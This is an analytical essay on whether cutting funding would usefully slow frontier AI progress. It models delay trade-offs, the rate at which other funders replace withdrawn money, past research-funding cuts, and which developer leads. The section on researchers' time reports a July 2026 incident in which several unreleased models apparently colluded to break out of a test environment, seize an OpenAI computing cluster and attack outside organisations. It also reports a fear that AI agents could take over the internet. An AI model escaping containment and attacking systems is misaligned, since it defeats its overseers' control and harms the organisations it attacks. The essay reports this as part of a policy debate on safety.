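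Their other argument is that developers need to be able to stop. Much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot withhold the model. Methods for containing a misbehaving AI also work only up to a certain level of capability. This argument supports the ability to stop more than it supports slower progress, because a developer whose budget has been halved can still release a model that fails its safety tests.

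### Other dangers during the delay

Delay also carries risks, because advanced AI might help prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and the later it arrives, the longer people live with those dangers. Nick Beckstead modelled this trade-off in a 2015 GiveWell blog post, *Differential technological development*, meant to inform a foundation's choice of which sciences to support.

He started with a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. That left 14 points for everything else, which he spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015. He assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible from the day it arrived. Bringing AI forward by one year then removes one year of other risk:

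14 points ÷ 85 years ≈ 0.16 points

This is 3.3% of the 5 points of AI risk. Speeding up by a year therefore makes extinction less likely if it raises AI risk by less than 3.3% of its value, for example from 5% to 5.1%, and more likely if it raises AI risk by more than that.

Beckstead did not try to estimate the actual increase, but he gave an illustration. Suppose that 20 more years of preparation would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year is then worth 0.125 points on average, less than the 0.16 points of other risk, so speeding up is the safer choice. As a share of AI risk, 0.125 points is 2.5%. Keeping that share fixed and changing the ratio of AI risk to all other risk reverses the verdict:

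| AI risk as a multiple of all other risk | Rise in AI risk that cancels a one-year speed-up | Safer choice if the actual rise is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% | Speed up |
| 0.36 (Beckstead's figures) | 3.29% | Speed up |
| 1 | 1.18% | Slow down |
| 3 | 0.39% | Slow down |
| 10 | 0.12% | Slow down |

The model favours speeding AI up only when AI risk is below a threshold, which is a little under half of all other risk combined. Under the model, someone who fears pandemics much more than AI should therefore want AI sooner. One commenter on the post thought AI was about ten times as dangerous as everything else, and concluded that the model still implied AI shouldn't be sped up. People who favour defunding usually rank AI among the greatest dangers, so the model tends to support their position on their own estimates.

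Beckstead's inputs are a poor guide to which of them is right. They are the median answers from a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, years before the current kind of AI existed, and Beckstead said he had little confidence in them. He also pointed out that the 5% must already include some assumption about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared. Spreading the other risks evenly is another weakness. If a dangerous technology would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, getting AI a year earlier does not reduce the risk from that technology.

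Carlsmith uses more recent figures but gets a similar background risk, putting the chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) removed all of that risk, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That is one hundredth of the AI risk each year if the risk is 10%, or one twentieth if it is 2%. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this, but decades of delay might not. He warns that other dangers could grow during the delay, especially if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

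Delay therefore stops being worthwhile at some point, even for people who care only about survival. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) places that point where another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than a year's exposure to other dangers would lower the chance of reaching launch. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith likewise criticises people who demand something close to proof of safety before any pause can end.

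### Benefits lost by people now alive

Another objection is that even if delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, the reduction is not worth the harm of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

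His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

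Nobody deciding about a slowdown faces that choice, however, because a slowdown postpones the launch rather than cancelling it. Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the best delay. Each year of waiting lowers AI risk by a fixed share of its value, but some people die before the launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

best delay = (1 ÷ *s*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *s*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk if the launch happens today, and *s* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Without superintelligence, people die at a rate of *m*, or 1 in 40 a year. After a successful launch, they die at a rate of *n*, or 1 in 1,400 a year. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

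| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

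The results in the middle of the table are sensitive to assumptions about how people value future life. If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. That delay rises to 2.6 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, but falls to zero if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good.

The death rate matters even more. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% a year is much too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is too long, because a constant rate of 0.75% would give people another 133 years on average, and the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But Carlsmith's figure is better for judging a slowdown of a few years, because the harm from that delay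 depends on deaths in those years. Bostrom accepts that the best delay could be considerably longer if medicine found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence.

Carlsmith's moral objection is that future people are a glaring omission from the model when their existence is at stake. Including them makes extinction much worse and strengthens the case for delay, as long as AI is the greater threat to their existence. Even counting only people now alive, the model does not support haste for anyone who takes the risk as seriously as most supporters of defunding do. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects safety to improve by 10% a year should want to wait nine years.

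### Time that researchers cannot use

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has taken both sides of the argument about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying how to prevent such behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

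Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why safety research depends on advanced models. Researchers need to study advanced models, because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones. They also need advanced models as assistants, since developers hope to automate much of the safety research. If both reasons are right, slowing capabilities research slows safety research too.

But the value of a slowdown depends on how much researchers learn before each level of capability arrives. A slowdown delays their access to the next model and gives them longer with the current one. That extra time is wasted only if they have little left to learn from the current model, as Amodei believes was the case in 2023. His argument was also weaker for institutions than for laboratories, because legislators could have used a slower 2023 to write rules on outside testing, regardless of how much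 researchers could learn from the models of the day.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now does so much of the work of building its successors. The second is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. Several unreleased models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, take over an OpenAI computing cluster and attack outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

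He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no calculation for this. His proposal would have rivals slow down together so that no developer gives up its commercial position, which suits a company in the lead. Even so, his position is consistent, since in both years he asked what researchers could do with the time.

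Carlsmith adds that the answer affects how people should slow down. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so solving a hard version of the problem without AI help would take them a very long time. AI systems could do the research faster, but this would require capable models and a lot of computing power. A slowdown that took those away would defeat much of its purpose. Some people would rather use the delay to increase human intelligence and leave the problem to smarter people. Carlsmith expects increasing human intelligence to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains.

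Time can also be wasted for political reasons. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules could also burden safety researchers with paperwork. These dangers apply mainly to public moratoria, because a foundation that stops funding a line of research creates no regulator and raises no public expectations. However, the foundation also cannot make anyone use the extra time well.

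### Overhang

A delay might also make later progress more abrupt. If developers stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, an overhang of unused computing power and ideas builds up. When training resumes, capabilities can jump several levels at once. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

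The overhang could grow quickly. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips would be 2.8 times as effective after a year without large training runs. But he expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

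An overhang can cancel some or all of the delay, and it moves time to a capability level where it is less useful. If developers stop for a year and then progress at double speed for a year, they end up where they would have been without stopping. At one and a half times the usual speed, they would still be half a year behind. Either way, they have spent a year at the old level and then less time than usual at each new one. By the reasoning of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this helps safety research at the level where progress stopped but hurts it at the more dangerous levels that follow.

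The strength of this objection to defunding depends on what the actor cuts. A rule against large training runs leaves chips idle and researchers free to improve their algorithms, so an overhang builds up. Cutting the whole research budget reduces experiments as well as training runs, and developers order fewer chips, which leaves less unused capacity for later. The worst case is an actor that keeps its money in reserve and then spends it all at once, because the reserve is itself an overhang.

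### How much slower, and which work

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the plan with five others, argues that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the final stage of development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. The plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China, and on companies being open about almost everything except their models' parameters.

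In the table of Bostrom's results above, only a starting risk of 80% justifies waiting that long. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, however, several companies in several countries would keep making slow progress instead of waiting and then launching, so some of the benefits would arrive along the way. Carlsmith also prefers gradual progress to a single long pause. In his version, developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and regulators could adjust the standard as they learned more. He doubts that restraint could last for decades, because governments can monitor large data centres much more easily than they can monitor people improving algorithms.

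The Institute for Progress is more sceptical. Its 2026 report examines a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools to pace automated AI research. The institute objects that "pacing" is vague and could mean many different policies. It also warns against taking any slowdown lightly, since more advanced AI could bring new medicines and faster economic growth.

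The institute finds good evidence that AI is taking over AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. In a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The evidence that this is already speeding up progress is weaker. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models improved on the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. This mixed evidence weakens the first of Amodei's two reasons but not the basic argument for slowing down, which applies whenever capabilities progress outpaces safety research.

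The institute instead proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power out of that research. Some would go into safety research and defences against dangerous AI, and the rest into spreading existing AI more widely, by serving more customers and building new applications. The institute thinks AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

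Fist and Khan make the same case in their guest post, but they are two of the people behind the report, so the post is not independent support for it. Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion, introduces the post by saying he sees a substantial chance of AI killing most people within a decade or two through engineered viruses. One reader thought the plan contradicted itself, because it would turn developers away from ever more capable models even though one of its goals is to extend America's lead in AI.

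Moving resources into serving customers has a similar problem. Customers already supply roughly two-thirds of the money for capabilities research, so having more of them would mean more money for it later. The thresholds would have to hold despite that pressure. The plan still has an advantage over a general cut, which might reduce safety work too, because it slows only the most dangerous research and moves part of the resources to safety.

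### When a month of delay is worth most

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks the value of delay depends on its timing. Bostrom gives the most explicit numbers. His more detailed model separates the years before AGI exists from the period when a developer has it but has not yet deployed it widely. In this model, safety research is fairly slow in the first period because researchers are working on predecessors of the system that matters. It speeds up once they have the system itself, which they can examine directly and use to work on its own safety, and slows again after they solve the easier problems.

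He assumes a rate of improvement for each stage. Converting the rates in one of his scenarios to months, and applying them to an AI risk of 20%, gives the following values:

| Stage | Assumed yearly fall in risk | Fall from one month of work | Effect on a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5% | 0.4% | −0.09 points |
| First three to four months with AGI | 70% | 9.5% | −1.9 points |
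| Following year | 25% | 2.4% | −0.5 points |
| Next five years | 5% | 0.4% | −0.09 points |
| After that | 2% | 0.2% | −0.03 points |

Bostrom's illustrative rates make a month just after AGI becomes available worth about 22 times as much as a month before. Nobody has measured these rates, but the reasoning behind them is plausible, and faster progress would strengthen it. An extra month gives researchers a sixth more time with a generation of models that lasts six months, but doubles their time if automated research cuts the generation to one month.

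Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would, so that the productive stage of safety work can begin early. With AGI five years away and a risk of 20%, for example, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than the default, but at a risk of 80% hurrying no longer helps. His conclusion is a direct argument against defunding today, mainly for people who share his concern for those who would die during a delay and who trust developers to pause. If developers hurried and then didn't pause, there would be less time for safety work both before and after AGI is built.

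A cut made now mostly adds time at the current level of capability. It delays all later models, but once its effect has passed, they follow one another as quickly as before. Its value depends on how close the dangerous systems are. The added months are less valuable if those systems are many years away. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, the period when extra time is more valuable has nearly begun, and current models are already worth studying closely. Early time is also more useful for legislation and for training new safety researchers than it appears from Bostrom's table, because both take years to produce results.

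These numbers give a rough value for *b* in the formula for a small cut, the reduction in risk per day of delay. With a 20% risk that falls by 5% a year, one day of delay lowers AI risk by about 0.0028 percentage points. Other dangers add back about 0.0003 points at Carlsmith's rate, leaving a net reduction of 0.0025. If an actor withholds $1 billion for a year and nobody replaces it, the three-and-a-half-day delay lowers the total risk by about 0.009 points, or roughly 1 in 11,000. The same delay just after AGI becomes available would lower it by about 0.23 points.

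An actor that can withdraw only once therefore has a reason to wait. An investor that refuses to buy new shares today may have no say in the company later, and a developer that gives up its lead now cannot use it to pause at the critical stage. Waiting is also risky, because the actor must recognise that stage when it comes and still have enough money or a large enough lead to make a difference. A foundation faces less of a dilemma, since it can refuse one grant this year and another the next.

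## Whether other money replaces what one funder withdraws

A funder that withdraws money slows capabilities research only if nobody else makes up the whole loss. Three numbers determine the size of the effect:

slowdown ≈ (funder's share of spending) × (1 − replacement rate) × (percentage change in progress per percentage change in spending)

The slowdown is the fraction by which progress falls below its usual speed. A 2% slowdown that lasts five years delays progress by 2% of five years, or about 37 days.

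The funder's share is the easiest of the three numbers to estimate, using the rough spending figures given earlier. The other two are much less certain.

### What sets the replacement rate

Nobody seems to have measured the replacement rate for AI investment, but basic economics shows what it depends on. When one investor withdraws, a developer that still wants the money has to offer other investors a better return. The better offer attracts new money, but it also makes some of the developer's plans too expensive to pursue. The result is:

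replacement rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the extra money that other funders supply when the return rises by one percentage point, and *d* is the amount developers cut from their plans when they have to pay one point more. If *s* is $30 billion and *d* is $10 billion, the replacement rate is 75%.

The replacement rate is high when many funders want the same thing from a project, and low when the departing funder wanted something that few others will pay for. It also rises over time, because new funders need months or years to find and judge projects. An investor that declines to buy newly issued Anthropic shares should expect a rate close to 100%, since a slightly lower price will attract other buyers.

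When a developer withdraws, much of the replacement money comes from its customers. If OpenAI stopped improving its models, customers would gradually move to rivals with better ones, and the rivals could spend the extra revenue on research. They could also hire OpenAI's researchers. But some of OpenAI's backers might invest outside AI instead, and rivals would need time to expand.

### How progress depends on computing power

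The best evidence on the last number in the formula concerns computing power rather than money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, doubling about every seven months.

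Their model has two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*C* is training compute, *E* is experiment compute, and *A* is algorithm quality. The function *F* converts compute, adjusted for algorithm quality, into a time horizon. The constants β and λ are positive. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

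If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. Better algorithms and bigger training runs then both advance in proportion to the growth of compute. As long as *F* is a power law, meaning that each doubling of its input multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, it follows that:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

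Whitfill and his co-authors checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms, so models within a family differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and his co-authors do not consider the result decisive.

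They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer still, and models would reach one-week tasks, for example, seven years late instead of two.

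The model assumes that research is limited by compute, not labour. Counting human staff separately makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. A bigger problem is that the model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In that case, a shortage of money would slow progress much less. This assumption was safer in 2025 than it is now that AI does so much of the research. Until such a singularity begins, though, a shortage of compute also limits how much research AI systems can do.

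It also matters whether a cut lowers the amount of compute or its rate of growth. Suppose a developer's exit permanently removes 6% of all research compute, and the rest keeps doubling every seven months. The industry is then where it would have been 19 days earlier:

delay = 7 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) ≈ 19 days

The industry stays 19 days behind, because compute is growing as fast as before. If the exit lowered the growth rate by 6% for five years, the industry would lose about 110 days of progress. One funder's withdrawal looks more like the 19-day case, unless the remaining funders expand more slowly every year afterwards.

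### Two cases over five years

In the examples below, the last number in the slowdown formula is one half, a round figure chosen for illustration. This means that a 1% cut in spending slows progress by 0.5%. The 6% cut just described would therefore lose 55 days of progress over five years, which is between the model's two results.

Suppose a foundation withdraws $50 million a year from total spending of $600 billion, and other funders replace half of it:

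($50 million ÷ $600 billion) × 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 years ≈ 55 minutes

Now suppose a developer with 15% of all spending stops, and others replace 60% of its spending:

0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 years ≈ 55 days

A total of $600 billion is close to Goldman Sachs' forecast for all American AI investment in 2026, most of which does not pay for capabilities research. The earlier estimate of $100 billion a year for the five frontier developers' research compute is a better basis for calculating each funder's share. It makes the foundation's share six times as large and OpenAI's about 25%. The last column of the table shows the one-off delay in the model by Whitfill and colleagues if compute keeps growing at its old rate after the cut.

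| Case | Share of spending | Replacement rate | Progress lost over five years | One-off delay if compute growth is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, $50m of $600bn | 0.008% | 50% | 55 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Foundation, $50m of $100bn | 0.05% | 50% | 5.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Developer with 15% | 15% | 60% | 55 days | 19 days |
| OpenAI, $25bn of $100bn | 25% | 60% | 91 days | 32 days |

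The $100 billion figure could be off by half in either direction, which would put the foundation's delay between about four and eleven hours. For OpenAI, the replacement rate matters more. If others replaced 90% of its spending instead of 60%, the delay would fall from 91 days to 23.

Based on the earlier estimate for the value of a day's delay, which assumed a 20% risk from AI, a delay of 91 days would lower the total risk by about 0.23 percentage points. A delay of five and a half hours would lower it by about 1 in 175,000.

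The replacement rates in these examples are assumptions. Past cuts to research funding give some idea of how realistic they are.

### Stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal grants only on cell lines that already existed. States, companies and private donors could still pay for work on new ones. The federal government had not funded this research before, so the policy cut funding only relative to what scientists had come to expect under President Clinton.

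*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by comparing how many papers by American authors and how many by authors elsewhere cited 16 founding articles in the field. It made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists pioneered both fields in 1998, but RNA interference faced no new restriction. Comparing the two fields removes trends that affected both, such as the growth of science in other countries.

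In 2002 and 2003, American stem cell research output, relative to other countries, was 59% lower than predicted from the comparison field. It was 29% lower on average from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

Much of the recovery came from other funders. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money for the research roughly matched public money in the years after the decision. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from anything federal grants paid for. State funding came after the recovery had begun, with New Jersey awarding the first grants in December 2005.

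Top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions were still somewhat behind in 2007. Researchers also found partners abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001. Scientists without new money or foreign partners could switch to animal or adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict.

These figures probably overstate how much research the world lost. They compare America with other countries, so a project that moved from Wisconsin to Israel would count as an American loss and a foreign gain. The field was also small, with only about $24 million in federal money in 2005, so a few rich donors could replace much of that. Even so, American researchers took about six years to catch up.

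### Sudden cuts at universities

Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, examined a much broader set of cuts. They had records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including whom each grant paid. They found 61 federal grant programmes, each covering a narrow field, whose funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They compared researchers who had relied on those programmes with others in the same departments who had not.

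After a cut, the affected researchers' federal money fell by about 28%, but their total funding fell by only 14%. In fields where companies already paid for some research, private money rose by 29%. These results allow a rough estimate of the replacement rate. Federal grants supplied about 80% of researchers' funding, so losing 28% of that would have cut the total by about 22% if nobody had replaced it:

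replacement rate ≈ (22 − 14) ÷ 22 ≈ 36%

The true rate may be much lower. The percentages are averages across researchers, not dollar totals, and private money's share of researchers' funding rose by only three percentage points.

The new money paid for different research. Publications fell by about 15%, mainly in basic research and in work that other scientists cite heavily. The chance that a researcher would start a high-tech company fell by about 80%, from a base of 0.23% a year. The chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be less important, and companies were more likely to own them. Babina and colleagues attribute most of this to the contracts, since companies usually claim rights over the research they pay for and federal agencies usually do not.

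Federal funding for the affected fields returned to its old level in under three years, but individual researchers' federal funding stayed lower for longer. These researchers also became about 30% less likely to work at a university. The study did not measure whether work moved to other countries.

A foundation that stopped supporting academic AI research might therefore push researchers towards company money, or into the companies themselves. Some of the research would continue, but the companies would own more of it and publish less. That is a poor result for a funder that wanted the research to stop, though less publication might slow the spread of dangerous methods.

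### The pause on virus experiments

Safety concerns led to another cut in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments likely to make the viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

The pause applied to every federal agency (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), so researchers could not simply apply to a different one. It did not apply to privately funded work. Agency heads could exempt a project urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

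The U.S. pause on funding high-risk virus research halted 21 projects, 10 of which later received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposals for such research one by one.

There is no count of how many of the other projects found money elsewhere, but the cases of two prominent researchers show what could happen. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had stopped his bird flu experiments during an earlier dispute. He had restarted them with money from another source when the government introduced new rules in 2013, according to the radio station WFDD. During the later pause, however, some of his approved proposals stayed on hold, and in December 2017 he was hoping to submit them again. In early 2019,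 more than four years after the pause began, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison received federal approval to continue his work, PBS Wisconsin reports.

The pause therefore seems to have delayed some experiments by at least three years, even though other money was legal and sometimes available. This is probably because few other funders wanted the research. Making bird flu more contagious produces nothing to sell, so *s* in the replacement formula was small. Of all these cases, the pause is the closest to defunding AI in its motive, because officials feared that the research itself could cause a disaster, but it is among the least similar economically.

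### British AI after 1973 and American science since 2025

Britain's cuts after the Lighthill report are the best-known example of a government withdrawing funding from AI research itself. The Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field and published his survey in 1973. He concluded that no part of AI had produced the major results its researchers had promised. The government then ended support for AI research at most British universities.

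Large-scale public funding took about ten years to return. In 1984 Britain launched the Alvey Programme in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a plan to build a new kind of computer. The programme supported information technology, including work on systems that store and use expert knowledge. In the meantime, some researchers had turned to industry. Donald Michie helped found the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 to do research and consultancy for companies.

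Nobody has measured how much research Britain lost the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. The slow return of public money suggests a low replacement rate, but the Lighthill report may also have discouraged other funders by arguing that AI did not work. A foundation that withdraws today because AI is becoming too powerful tells investors that AI does work, which may lead some of them to invest more.

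The cuts to American science since 2025 are harder to assess, partly because the White House wants to move money towards AI while overall federal research funding falls. A computer scientist with a grant from a general science programme can still lose it, and may turn to companies for funding.

It is too early to see most of the effect on AI research. In Babina and colleagues' data, publications began to fall only in the second or third year after a cut, so the effects of a grant lost in 2025 might not show until 2027 or 2028. The effect on frontier models will probably be small, because the government pays for at most about 5% of capabilities research.

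### An industry that pays for itself

All these cases involve research that depended heavily on public money. Frontier AI gets about two-thirds of its money from customers and most of the rest from investors and lenders. No outside funder provides a share comparable to the 80% that federal agencies provided in the university study.

Other money can also arrive much faster. Harvard needed several years to raise money and build separate stem cell laboratories, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, about 2,700 times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Companies were also more willing to replace federal money when they could own the results, and AI developers own and sell their frontier models. The replacement rate for a cut by a foundation or an ordinary investor is therefore likely to be well above the 36% estimated for universities.

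In 2004 the American government cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, its defence research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. Babina and colleagues note that one reason was the growth of corporate funding.

A very large withdrawal could be harder to replace. A few donors could match the federal stem cell budget, but OpenAI's research compute costs about $25 billion a year. Several of the biggest technology companies would have to borrow or sell shares to spend much more. If investors became nervous at the same time, developers would have to offer much higher returns and would drop more of their plans. The replacement rate for a large actor would therefore probably be lowest if it withdrew during a fall in the market.

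Lost revenue can also make the effect of a cut grow over time. A university laboratory that loses a grant for one year mostly loses one year's work, but a developer that falls behind may also lose customers and so have less to spend on its next model. Much of that lost revenue would go to the developer's rivals, though, and so stay within the industry.

### Where a funder is harder to replace

A small funder might have more influence over early ideas than its share of spending suggests. Companies rarely replaced the basic research that disappeared after federal cuts. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the algorithm behind Google while working as students on a grant from three federal agencies. A foundation might similarly be the only funder interested in an unusual approach to AI. If it refused, years could pass before anyone else tried the approach.

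Funders would find it hard to know which ideas matter. To reliably identify the next important method, a funder would have to be better informed than most developers. Christiano's argument that companies would have developed training from human feedback anyway also applies here, because the delay lasts only until someone else finds the idea. That may not take long once thousands of researchers and AI systems are looking for improvements.

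Trained researchers take longer to replace, because a doctorate usually takes several years and companies often hire people trained on public grants. In the study by Babina and colleagues, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers accounted for most of the fall in new high-tech companies. Cutting support for doctoral students could therefore reduce the supply of AI researchers for years. But the shortage would come late, affect safety research too, and matter less as AI systems took over more of the work. The cut might also send students to frontier developers sooner.

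Chips are the hardest thing to replace quickly, because more money cannot immediately produce more of them. The effect of one actor leaving therefore depends on what happens to the chips it was using. If a developer stops renting computers and the owner rents them to a rival for the same kind of work, capabilities research has as much compute as before, so the replacement rate is 100% even if no new money enters the industry.

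If the developer keeps the chips and uses them for safety research, rivals have to wait for new ones. Using the chips to serve its existing customers would also keep them out of capabilities research, and would keep some of those customers' money from going to rivals. A cloud company could have a similar effect by refusing to rent chips for capabilities research, as long as it did not sell them to someone who would allow that use.

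The difference could be large for OpenAI, which accounts for 25% of spending. If it stopped capabilities research for a year and others replaced 60% of its computing power, the slowdown formula gives a delay of about 18 days. If it kept its chips and others could replace only 10% in that year, the delay would be about 41 days.

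## Who leads when a cautious actor withdraws

If OpenAI stopped capabilities research, it would slow the industry but also fall behind, and a rival would be more likely to build the first dangerous systems. How much the world gained would depend partly on how careful that rival was. This part of the result is the composition effect, *K* in the formula for a small cut.

### What a change of leader costs

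Suppose that the risk depends on which developer is in the lead when dangerous systems arrive. A careful leader carries a 10% risk of disaster, and a reckless one carries 20%. The careful developer has a 40% chance of leading, which drops to 10% if it withdraws from most of its capabilities research. The average risk is then:

before: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

after: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%

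The composition effect is 3 percentage points. More generally:

*K* = fall in the careful developer's chance of leading × difference in risk between the two leaders

The withdrawal is worthwhile only if the delay reduces risk by more than 3 points. At the earlier estimate of 0.0025 points per day, that takes more than 1,200 days, or over three years. A five-year withdrawal by a developer of OpenAI's size would add about 91 days of delay, which reduces risk by 0.23 points. With a 10-point difference in risk, that gain disappears if the careful developer's chance of leading falls by more than 2.3 percentage points. With Bostrom's illustrative rates for the months just after AGI becomes available, about seven weeks of delay would be enough to reach the 3-point threshold.

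Nobody has measured how much riskier a reckless leader would be than a careful one, and the difference could be much smaller than 10 points. Grace argues that it is futile for the more safety-minded side to win if it cannot make its systems safe. If the risk were 19% with a careful leader and 20% with a reckless one, the same change in who leads would raise the overall risk by only 0.3 points.

Even a small funder can affect who leads. For a small cut, the delay and the composition effect shrink in the same proportion, so the funder's size does not change which is larger. Whose budget the cut reduces matters more. An investor that refuses new shares in the reckless developer slows the field a little and improves the careful developer's chances. If it refuses only the careful developer's shares, it still slows the field but worsens those chances. A foundation that stops paying for academic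 research that every developer can read probably leaves their order mostly unchanged, so its *K* is close to zero.

### Competition between equally careful teams

The example treats each developer's risk as fixed, but a developer may take more precautions when it has fewer rivals close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this effect of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

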